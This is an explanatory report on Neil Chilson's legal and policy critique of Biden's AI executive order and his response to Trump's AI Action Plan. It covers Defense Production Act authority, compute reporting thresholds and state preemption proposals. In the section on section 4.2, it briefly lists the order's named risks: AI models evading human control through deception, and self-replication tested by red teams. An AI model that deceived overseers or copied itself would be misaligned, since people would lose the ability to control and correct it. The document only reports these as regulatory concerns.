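# Neil Chilson on Biden's AI executive order and Trump's AI Action Plan

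## Who Neil Chilson is and what the two AI policies did

Neil Chilson is a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. He opposed President Joe Biden's executive order on AI and broadly welcomed President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan. In Executive Order 14110 (the "Biden order"), signed on October 30, 2023, Biden ordered federal agencies to produce many guidelines, reports and proposed rules on AI, and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. On July 23, 2025, the Trump White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the "plan"), which recommends ways to speed up AI development, build the data centers and power supply behind it, and spread American AI abroad.

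### Chilson's career

Chilson studied computer science at Harding University and the University of Illinois, earned a law degree at George Washington University, and practiced telecommunications law at the firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer. In January 2014, according to the biography that the Abundance Institute (2025) supplied to Congress, he joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. There he advised Maureen Ohlhausen, who later became the commission's acting chairman. The FTC's *Neil Chilson* dates his appointment as Acting Chief Technologist to July 2017; some later biographies omit the "Acting". In that role he worked on the economics of privacy, convened a workshop on "informational injury" (roughly, the harm people suffer when someone misuses data about them) and set up a working group on blockchain. When he later warned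 Congress about guidance, meaning documents in which an agency recommends conduct without formally requiring it, he drew on the way the FTC had used such documents in its own cases.

After the FTC, he worked at Stand Together, a philanthropic group, where he guided grants and research on technology policy. The International Center for Law & Economics' profile of him also lists the Charles Koch Institute among his employers. He then became a senior research fellow at the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a research center at Utah State University.

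Chilson was at the Center for Growth and Opportunity when Biden signed the order, and had not yet joined the Abundance Institute. His witness biography at the Senate Rules Committee, apparently from his appearance there on September 27, 2023, lists him at the center. On November 6, a week after the signing, he discussed the order on the television network C-SPAN, and the center's *Neil Chilson on Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology* presents the interview as the work of one of its own people. He told viewers that it is hard to draw a line between AI and computers in general, and that this was a big problem for the order. He expanded on this complaint before Congress the following spring.

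On March 21, 2024, Chilson testified as the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy. According to the University of Utah, Christopher Koopman, the institute's founder and chief executive, had earlier helped launch CGO, so Chilson had moved between closely related organizations. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), his prepared testimony, describes the institute's mission as "creating an environment for emerging technologies to germinate, develop, and thrive", with the goal of widespread prosperity. An organization with that mission will tend to consider a rule's drawbacks before its benefits, and readers can expect the same of Chilson's work there.

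His dislike of new technology regulation predates both the job and the Biden order, though. The Senate biography lists a 2019 Washington Post article, written during Trump's first term, whose title called a new federal regulator for big technology companies a disaster. In May 2023 he argued in USA Today against a pause in AI development. Whatever else explains his different verdicts on the two policies, that dislike did not begin as a response to a Democrat's order on AI.

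### What a president can order without Congress

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, not a statute. The president can use it only to tell agencies how to use powers that the Constitution or an existing law already gives them, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order. The Supreme Court enforced that limit on presidential power in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills by executive order, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

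A colleague of Chilson's similarly explained in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A Closer Look at Federal Policy on AI* that a president can use an executive order to set priorities for cabinet agencies within their existing jurisdiction, but cannot make new law with it. The essay goes on to criticize Biden's order, but this point is uncontroversial. Presidents have less control over independent regulators such as the FTC. Biden left them out of the order's definition of "agency" and only "encouraged" the FTC to consider making rules on AI. Chilson doubted that the softer verb meant much, since presidents nominate the commissioners.

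In his testimony, Chilson accepted that a president may order agencies to gather information, urge them to apply their existing authority to a new technology, and manage the government's own use of AI. He called some of these steps advisable. But a president needs a statute to impose duties on private companies that may have no contract with the government. For the duties in section 4.2(a), Biden cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Chilson argued that the DPA was not a sufficient legal basis for those duties.

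### What section 4.2 required

The Federal Register published Biden's executive order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the reporting requirements.

They applied to any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data without human-labeled examples. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is useful across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it easier for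 non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

These companies had to give the government, "on an ongoing basis", information on:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and cybersecurity protections around it;
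- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which are enough to run a copy of the model), and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, along with any steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards body. Until NIST produced that guidance, companies had to report any red-team tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

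Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, and no model had to reach a passing score. It is less clear whether companies had to run tests at all. The interim wording covers only tests that a company "has conducted", which suggests that a company that ran no tests had no results to report. Twenty state attorneys general read the section as requiring companies to test as well as report, and Chilson quoted their letter in his testimony.

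Anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

The definition of a dual-use model is awkward to apply to a model that does not exist yet, because its dangerous abilities show up only during or after training. Computing power is easier to measure and plan. Biden therefore told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and he set interim thresholds himself. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also covered any cluster whose machines sat in one data center, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second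 for training AI. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, but real training runs are well below the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

Subsections 4.2(c) and (d) dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks, and to make sure their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. These provisions relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Chilson's argument about the DPA concerned only section 4.2(a).

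### How large a model crosses the line

A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model, which gives the 6.

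Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26

That total is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would be 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would not have had to report the model under the interim rule. This calculation is for a dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them at a time. If this trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, the same training would take about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold.

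Much smaller projects can cross the biological threshold. A model with 10 billion parameters crosses it after training on 1.7 trillion tokens. Such a model arguably falls short of the "tens of billions" of parameters in the order's definition, so the interim thresholds and the definition were not fully consistent.

Defenders of compute thresholds acknowledge that computing power is only a proxy for danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using such thresholds to identify models for notification and closer scrutiny, with evaluations then informing the choice of safety measures. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures as the technology changes. Biden's order let the Commerce Department raise or lower the threshold for models, but the department's only published proposal for a permanent rule kept it at 10^26.

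### The 2024 reporting proposal

That attempt came on September 11, 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau, which runs export controls and surveys the defense industry for the Commerce Department, proposed to put the reporting on a regular schedule. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that developers and owners of hardware would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The thresholds remained 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, but the networking speed rose from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300. According to the summary in AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence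 Models* (2024), covered companies with nothing to report would also have to affirm that each quarter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in its announcement that the government needed the information to make sure these technologies were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks, and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state groups. Freshfields' *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024) gives October 11 as the deadline for public comments. The department did not finish the rule in the roughly three months that remained before Biden left office.

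The proposal has probably lapsed, but there is no clear sign that it was formally withdrawn. Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, yet the department's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal at the "Final Rule Stage". Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced that agenda in September 2025. An agenda lists only what a department intends to do, and the entry may have been a leftover. Still, the same agenda had an entry for rescinding another Biden rule, the January 2025 "diffusion" rule on exports of advanced chips, and no comparable entry for the reporting proposal. A 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not include the proposal among pending, completed or withdrawn rules, but the firm covers only rules that affect international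 trade, so the omission is not strong evidence either way.

### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that this immediately halted the order's main safety and transparency requirements for developers, though some of what agencies had built under it remained. Three days later, on January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which set a new policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI and gave senior White House officials 180 days to produce an action plan.

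The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work. On February 6 it asked the public to comment by March 15. The plan appeared on July 23, a day after the 180-day deadline. It has three pillars: accelerating AI innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international AI diplomacy and security.

The plan differs from the Biden order in legal form as well as in content. It recommends actions for federal agencies and does not itself impose a duty on any company. Chilson's main legal complaint about section 4.2 of the order, that a president had regulated private firms without Congress, therefore hardly applies to the plan, so his approval of the plan has to rest on policy.

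Chilson's public record on the two policies consists of testimony, a filing and interviews. He gave his prepared testimony against the Biden order to a House subcommittee on March 21, 2024, with a footnote saying the views were his own and not necessarily the Abundance Institute's. On March 14, 2025, a day before OSTP's deadline, he and Josh T. Smith, also of the institute, filed a written comment on what Trump's plan should contain. He gave the interviews in July 2025, when the plan came out and he could compare it with what he and Smith had asked for.

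## His testimony to Congress against the Biden order

Chilson first commented on the Biden order within hours, before he had seen its text. On October 30, 2023, he posted a thread on X that sorted the White House press release into "the good/OK, the bad, and the ugly". He opened by warning that only a press release was available so far, which he said boded ill for the transparency of what would follow. Americans for Prosperity (2024), an advocacy group that also opposed the order, reprinted this opening.

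The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who favors stricter oversight of the largest models, covered the thread in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023). By his account, Chilson had feared new agencies and perhaps international agreements. Mowshowitz hoped the full text would reassure him, since it mostly called for reports, which Chilson had labeled "good/OK".

On March 21, 2024, Chilson told a House subcommittee that the order usurped Congress's role and that legislation or the courts might need to correct it. The hearing transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), shows that two other critics testified with him, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute. The only witness to defend the order was Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited. The majority picks most of the witnesses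 at such hearings, so the three-to-one split doesn't indicate what experts in general thought. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat present, read out praise for the order from witnesses the Republicans had called to an earlier hearing.

### The size of the order

Chilson began his written testimony with the order's length. At just under 20,000 words, it was the third longest of more than nine thousand executive orders that the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had collected. The two longer ones, from 1951 and 1980, set out the manual for military courts-martial. Chilson also said the order was 88 times the median length, which implies a median of about 227 words. That multiple is less informative than the ranking because presidents have signed thousands of short orders on routine matters, which pull the median down.

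He then counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. The other 76 were mostly projects, processes, plans and events. By this count, Mowshowitz's phrase "pile of reports" understates the order, which called for nearly twice as many guidance documents as reports. But only 8% of the deliverables were proposed regulations, which can eventually bind companies directly.

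Connolly asked Chilson why the order's length bothered him so much. Chilson answered that the order looked like legislation and could pass for a statute if it had a bill number on top. Connolly was unimpressed, and reasonably so. A president could write 20,000 words on how agencies should buy software without taking any power from Congress. Whether Biden's order took any depends on which powers he used.

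Chilson thought the order was strongest on the government's own use of AI, for instance in criminal justice, and he regretted that Biden had not done more to protect civil liberties from government misuse of the technology.

### Whether the DPA covers the reporting requirements

Most of his legal argument concerned the reporting requirements in section 4.2(a). Biden cited the Defense Production Act as authority for them, but no particular section. Chilson argued that Congress had passed the act to get goods produced. Title I lets the government require manufacturers to fill its contracts first, and Title III lets it spend money to expand production. Section 4.2(a) did neither. He wrote that the main results would be "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

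He named section 705, in Title VII, as the most likely basis. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, broadly allows the president to obtain information from "any person", and to require reports and record-keeping, as he finds necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or the administration of this chapter", meaning the DPA. In 2003 Congress added that this includes studies of the industrial base's capability to support the national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

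Section 705 allows a president to demand information from private companies, whether or not they have a government contract. The section is meant for collecting paperwork, so Biden's order isn't open to objection for producing nothing else. The word "ongoing" in the order isn't much of a problem either, since the power lasts as long as the act is in force and for two years afterwards.

Chilson's argument about purpose was stronger. The information has to help the president administer the DPA, and he argued from the act's opening findings that it addresses one specific danger, that domestic industry might fail to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. But the act's definition of "national defense" is wider. As Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* points out, the definition covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that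 could help someone attack the power grid arguably falls within it.

The answer may differ between the parts of section 4.2(a). A count of large computing clusters, with their locations and computing power, looks much like an ordinary industrial survey. It is harder to see how the government would learn about industrial capacity from a company's red-team results for a consumer chatbot, unless the military plans to rely on the same model.

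Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, asked whether a president could use the same justification to demand secrets from firms in any new field of technology. Chilson replied that the order offered no limiting principle. Section 705 does contain some limits, though they are loose and leave a lot to the president's discretion. The president must issue regulations ensuring that a competent authority first defines the scope and purpose of each inquiry, and that no federal agency already has adequate data.

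One of his spoken answers went further than his written testimony. Asked whether any president had used the DPA to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production, Chilson said he knew of no case before the Biden order. Yet he had written that the government commonly uses section 705 for "industrial base assessments", which depend on information from companies. He may have left those out because they help the government decide where to expand production. Later in the hearing he said, more carefully, that nobody had used the act on AI or for a regulatory purpose like this one.

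### Pending bills and the missing emergency

Chilson also argued that the president cannot use the DPA to bypass the Constitution, which gives lawmaking power to Congress. He said Congress was already working on AI, citing 78 active bills in his written testimony and 28 in his spoken statement. Connolly replied that none of the 28 had become law, that half of the 31 laws this Congress had passed named post offices, and that a president has to act when Congress will not.

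Neither argument does much to settle whether section 705 gives the president this power. Pending bills do not remove a power the section already grants, and the president does not gain a new one because Congress is slow to act. The steel seizure case of 1952 is of limited help to Chilson because the Supreme Court noted that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947, whereas in March 2024 Congress had not finished considering the pending bills. His constitutional objection therefore depends on his reading of the DPA and adds little to it.

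His remaining objection was that the DPA is an emergency power and there was no emergency. AI was advancing quickly, he argued, but as part of a long trend. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. The United States was well ahead in AI. Congress had shown it could legislate on most of the harms Biden listed, such as fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. Biden had not said what the emergency was or when it would end.

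This is legally the weakest of his objections. Section 705 does not mention an emergency, and Chilson cited no provision that requires the president to declare one. People often call the DPA an emergency law because it originated in the Korean War, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers also wrote of "emergency and war powers", but these terms describe the act's history and much of its use rather than a condition on gathering information.

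Chilson may have sensed the problem. In his five-minute spoken statement, he no longer gave the lack of an emergency as a separate objection. He argued instead that nothing threatened the supply of AI, that section 4.2 would not increase that supply even if something did, and that the DPA could not replace legislation. This argument is better because it does not depend on the act requiring an emergency.

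### The administration's case, and how lawyers read it

Biden's stated aim in section 4.2 was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", and elsewhere in the order he named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as pressing security risks. In Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, his adviser Ben Buchanan argued more simply that companies should notify the government of large-scale development and share their test results because AI has to be safe before it reaches the public. That is a reasonable policy aim, but it helps Chilson's legal argument, since making products safe for the public sounds like regulation rather than defense supply. The Commerce Department later argued that the government needed to know whether the technology was reliable and could withstand attack, which fits the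 DPA better.

Turner Lee did not make the statutory argument either. She called the order preparation, not overreach, and said Biden had turned to the DPA because Congress had not acted. She stressed that the DPA applied only to specific parts of the order. Huddleston objected that Congress had written the DPA for national security crises and Biden was not responding to one. Thierer said the order turned the DPA "on its head" and quoted a letter from twenty state attorneys general, who said the order tried to regulate technological development, not to produce anything. None of the four witnesses discussed the wording of section 705 aloud.

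Opinion outside the hearing was more evenly divided. On the day the order was issued, Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the DPA as an authority that presidents routinely use to oversee American companies. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, listed the DPA among the existing powers a White House could use on AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranked it among the most promising, but said that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the order a mixed review but thought that its use of the DPA "surely strains the law's intent". Morrison Foerster's lawyers left the question open.

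No court appears to have ruled on it before Trump revoked the order. Americans for Prosperity's sister foundation sued for records showing which DPA powers the administration was relying on, but a win would not have settled what the act authorizes.

The question still matters even though the order has ended. Lawfare, a legal publication, wrote in 2026 that Biden's use of Title VII makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, though each demand needs its own legal basis. Chilson had warned of such a precedent. Congress may also change what the DPA covers. The Congressional Research Service has analyzed a bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, with provisions on the definition of national defense and the collection of information.

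On balance, Chilson overstated his case when he wrote that the DPA "cannot" support the reporting requirements. Section 705 gave the administration a respectable argument for them, which was probably good for computing clusters but more doubtful for safety tests.

### How much software counts as AI

Chilson also criticized the rest of the order, but without claiming that Biden lacked the power to act. The order defined AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Chilson thought this definition covered social media feeds, search engines, targeted advertising, insurance models and the bots in video games. He also cited *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), by the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, for the view that the definition probably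 covers financial software from the 1980s. At the hearing, he gave formulas in complicated spreadsheets as another example.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a spreadsheet that uses a fixed formula. The formula makes a prediction, a person chose its objective, and the result affects somebody's life, so it meets the first half of Biden's definition. But the definition also requires the system to turn its inputs into a model "through analysis in an automated manner" and use that model to suggest options. A formula written by hand arguably fails this requirement. If the spreadsheet instead fits the formula to past loans, which ordinary office software has done for decades, it probably passes. So Chilson's examples stretch the definition a little, but he was right that it reaches far beyond chatbots.

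Biden's order took its definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, during Trump's first term, according to the U.S. Code. Chilson knew this, but argued that the vague definition had mattered little in that act because Congress passed it to boost the government's own work on AI, and a software company could ignore it without legal consequences. Under the order, he argued, dozens of agencies would use the same definition to write guidance and rules for others.

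This is a fair reply, and not only opponents of the order disliked the definition. In *On the Executive Order*, Mowshowitz called it "quite a terrible definition" that could catch things nobody meant to cover and miss systems that Biden wanted to include. But the definition didn't affect who had to report under section 4.2, which depended on thresholds for computing power. For everything else, an agency still needed authority from some other statute. Chilson warned that the Labor Department's best practices on AI at work could affect every employer in the country, but a broad definition gave the department no new power over employers.

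### From guidance to legal duty

Chilson expected most of the trouble to come from formally nonbinding documents. The Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* (2023) made the same prediction and noted that the government's buying power would increase the effect. Chilson's example came from the FTC, where he had worked. Congress requires the commission to police "unfair" and "deceptive" business practices, and guidance can be relevant to both.

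If a company falsely advertises that it follows a government standard, the FTC may have a deception case. The FTC can also act against a company that never mentions the standard. For example, if an agency publishes best practices for data security, a company skips some of them, and hackers steal its customers' records, the FTC can cite the best practices as evidence that the company's security was unfair. The company may face large costs and years of FTC-enforced restrictions, even though the best practices were voluntary when published. Chilson added that courts might similarly treat NIST's new AI testing standards as the standard of care in negligence suits.

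FTC guidance can count against a company in court. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court cited an FTC guidebook on data security when it held that a hotel company had fair notice that its practices might be unlawful. But ignoring guidance is not itself a violation. The FTC must still show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits.

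The FTC had this power before Biden signed the order, and NIST had already published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. The order would have given the commission many more documents to cite, a smaller change than the "new regime of regulatory oversight" Chilson described.

There is also some tension in his position. Later in the same testimony he praised the American approach to software, which relies on general laws against fraud and unfair practices and on negligence suits after someone gets hurt. Yet he feared that these same laws would make guidance binding in practice. He could reply that the laws are fine and that the danger is officials writing best practices for a technology too varied for any one agency to understand. But without guidance, a company may learn what counts as reasonable care only when it loses a case.

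### Open-source software

Chilson gave open-source software one short paragraph. He said it was unclear how the order applied to open source, worried that open projects would struggle to comply with new regulations, and cited an open letter in which the investor Marc Andreessen and others said the order threatened open source's ability to compete with proprietary platforms. The concern has some merit, because anyone can copy and change an open model, and there may be no company behind it with lawyers to handle paperwork.

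The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favor openness, reached a different conclusion. According to *Reactions to the Executive Order*, they noted that the reporting threshold was well above any open project to date and that the order left out the measures they feared most, such as licensing. Chilson told the subcommittee that a Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had a rulemaking under way on open models. The agency was actually collecting comments for a report, and in July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not, for the time being, impose the restrictions Chilson had feared.

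### What reporting would have cost

Chilson told the subcommittee that developers might keep their models artificially small to stay under the threshold, or move abroad to countries that were courting AI companies. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also expected some firms to build just below the threshold, as Nvidia had done with chips when the government restricted exports. Mowshowitz doubted that the burden was heavy. He argued that a company that can pay for that much computing power can afford to write a report about it, and he asked whether anyone could point to a part of complying that was hard.

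Confidential information that companies report to the Commerce Department might also be stolen. Mace reminded the witnesses that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before, and asked whether the department could keep companies' secrets from China. "No, and we should not have to," Chilson said. Turner Lee said yes. Section 705 makes it a crime for officials to willfully disclose confidential information, but that offers little protection against theft by a foreign intelligence service.

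Chilson supported his legal argument with statutes and a Congressional Research Service report on the DPA, but he had no comparable evidence on costs. His only estimate, given in his spoken statement, was that the order would redirect at least tens of millions of tax dollars and hundreds of thousands of hours of government effort. He gave no source for it and did not estimate what a company would spend. There was not yet much to measure. He had heard that the government asked some companies in mid-December 2023 to start filing information, but he understood that no existing model had reached the threshold.

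## His response to the revocation and his proposals for a new plan

Chilson had expected Trump to revoke the Biden order. In Onward's podcast *AI Policy under the Trump Administration, with Neil Chilson*, from the weeks before the inauguration, he pointed to the Republican platform's promise to repeal it. He predicted that Trump would worry less than Biden about bias and misinformation, and more about staying ahead of China. On January 24, 2025, four days after the revocation, he and three colleagues at the Abundance Institute published "Resetting AI Regulation: Key Takeaways from EO 14110's Repeal". In the March 2025 filing, he and Josh T. Smith wrote that they "strongly support" the policy of AI dominance that Trump had set in Executive Order 14179.

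In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his written testimony for an April 2 hearing of a House antitrust subcommittee, Chilson (2025) credited Trump with moving the federal conversation about AI from fear to opportunity. At the hearing, he called this "a welcome change" (transcript in House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

Chilson also made a complaint about the Biden order that had played little part in his 2024 testimony. He wrote that Biden had tried to "corral the biggest players into a soft standard-setting cabal", which he said would have hurt smaller companies. His source was a news article about the investor Marc Andreessen's alarm after meeting with the administration. This is weak evidence because Andreessen had signed an open letter against the order. The order's reporting thresholds also exempted small developers, which counts against Chilson's claim.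 He had been milder on the Onward podcast, where he said that many AI companies asking for regulation meant well, though the rules they wanted could still keep out competitors.

### What the revocation changed

The revocation immediately ended companies' duty to share safety test results, as Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, wrote that week. But the Conference Board, a business research group, noted that agencies had already finished much of the work Biden assigned them, and the law firm Mintz called the repeal partly symbolic.

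The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and develops guidelines for them, also survived. The Commerce Department had set it up under its own long-standing powers, as ARI (MacKenzie's group) explained, so Trump could revoke Biden's order without closing the institute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* instead credited Biden's order with creating it.

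The revocation was only a partial victory for Chilson. It ended the duties he considered illegal, but he had expected most of the trouble to come from guidance, and guidance documents remain published after an order is revoked. The FTC or a court could still cite them. Their fate depended on Executive Order 14179, in which Trump gave officials 180 days to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The revocation also removed part of what Chilson had liked in the order. Frazier (2025) pointed out in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that the revocation reversed Biden's direction to the government to adopt AI itself.

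### Pressure on the states

By March 2025, Chilson was more worried about the states than about Washington. Chilson and Smith's filing that month, *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence...* (2025), has the institute's name at the top, but they say their views are not necessarily the institute's. They counted more than 700 AI bills before state legislatures at the end of February and expected the total to pass 1,000. Most bills never become law, so the number overstates the burden, and Chilson conceded in April that some were "helpful and targeted". But Colorado had already passed a broad AI law that, Chilson and Smith wrote, "no one knows how to implement".

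Their main remedy was an executive order against this "patchwork". Trump would use it to declare that the country should have a single, "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led" approach to AI regulation. The rules would apply to particular uses of AI, on the theory that a general-purpose model poses no risk to consumers until somebody applies it to something.

A declaration like that would not bind a state, so Chilson and Smith proposed several kinds of leverage:

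- Federal departments would issue guidance on which state AI rules make a state ineligible for federal money, including funds from the CHIPS Act (subsidies for making semiconductors) and BEAD (a $42 billion program for broadband).
- Agencies would give priority in permitting to projects in states that the administration considered friendly to AI.
- Federal contractors would be exempt from state AI rules that would hinder their work under a contract.
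- The FTC would send state legislatures comments on how proposed AI laws would affect competition.

The FTC comments are the mildest of these, since a legislature could ignore them. The funding proposal is much harsher, and it seems inconsistent with Chilson's testimony the year before, when he warned that supposedly voluntary guidance becomes binding in practice. Guidance on which laws would make a state lose its broadband money would bind the state much more directly than a list of best practices.

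They also wanted Trump to ask Congress for preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. They suggested three approaches. The first would limit developers' liability for damage that other people do with their AI models. The second, a "safe harbor", would exempt developers from other state and federal requirements if they followed a short set of practices. The third, a "right to compute" based on a Montana bill, would let a government restrict the lawful private use of computing power only if the restriction was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights, and many ordinary regulations would fail it.

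Finally, the attorney general would prepare to support a private lawsuit under the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. Such a suit had modest prospects. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though farmers in other states bore most of the costs. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would have a similar defense.

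Trump later used some of the same tools in an order of December 11, 2025, which told several agencies to act against state AI laws. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order came after some Republicans had failed to get a moratorium on such laws through Congress. The order does not itself invalidate any state law, according to the law firm Baker Botts, but it provides for lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) makes an objection in its title that also applies to the filing. If the White House blocks state rules before Congress has written any, nothing specific to AI replaces them. Chilson would presumably repeat his 2024 answer that general laws on fraud, civil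 rights and unsafe products already cover most harms.

### Review, a sandbox and a standards body

Nearly every federal agency can find some reason to regulate AI, and Chilson and Smith wanted the White House to restrain them all. Their model was Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993 to set up the modern system of White House review for major regulations. Under their version, the vice president's office and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which runs that system, would review every proposed federal rule on AI.

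The reviewers would apply a cost-benefit test. They would ask how much a rule would raise compliance costs and reduce innovation and competition, which useful applications it might delay, whether it would help or hurt the country's position abroad, and whether something simpler, such as an industry standard, would work as well. They would also ask whether the rule "significantly" reduces "empirical and significant risks".

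Most of these are sensible questions to ask about any rule, but the word "empirical" may make the test harder for some rules to pass. Supporters of a rule against dangers that have already hurt people, such as faulty medical software, can cite those injuries, while supporters of a rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe have none to cite. On Onward, Chilson said he was not an absolutist and that precaution makes sense where the risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm is high and reasonably certain. He thought the evidence for AI fell well short of that. Somebody who puts the risk higher will see the proposed test as biased against the rules that matter most.

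The second proposal was a regulatory sandbox, in which a company gets temporary relief from certain rules while officials supervise it. Chilson and Smith pointed to Utah, which runs one for AI. If a rule written for older devices required a procedure that made no sense for a company's X-ray-reading software, the company could apply to the sandbox, whose staff would help it negotiate a time-limited agreement with the regulator. If the trial went well, the staff could recommend changing the rule for everyone.

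This would give regulators evidence they often lack. But an agency can waive only what the law allows, so the sandbox could not suspend requirements that Congress has written into a statute. Chilson and Smith also wanted the staff to monitor the companies and to act as a "pro-innovation advocate" for them, and those two jobs conflict.

They would have kept AISI but renamed it the AI Standards Institute and returned it to the ordinary structure of NIST. They argued that a standards body loses credibility if it makes controversial policy decisions that belong to elected officials. They also wanted the chief AI officers Biden had placed in agencies to focus on putting AI to use, and every agency head to write a plan for speeding up AI development over the next 90 days.

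### Who should pay when AI does harm

On liability, Chilson and Smith distinguished the developer, which builds a general-purpose model, from the deployer, which turns the model into a product for a particular use. They wanted the law to focus on deployers. A developer usually can't control how others adapt its model or foresee every use. If it were liable for all of them, it would severely limit what the model could do, and might stop it from discussing sensitive subjects. Large companies could afford the lawsuits, but small and open-source developers could not.

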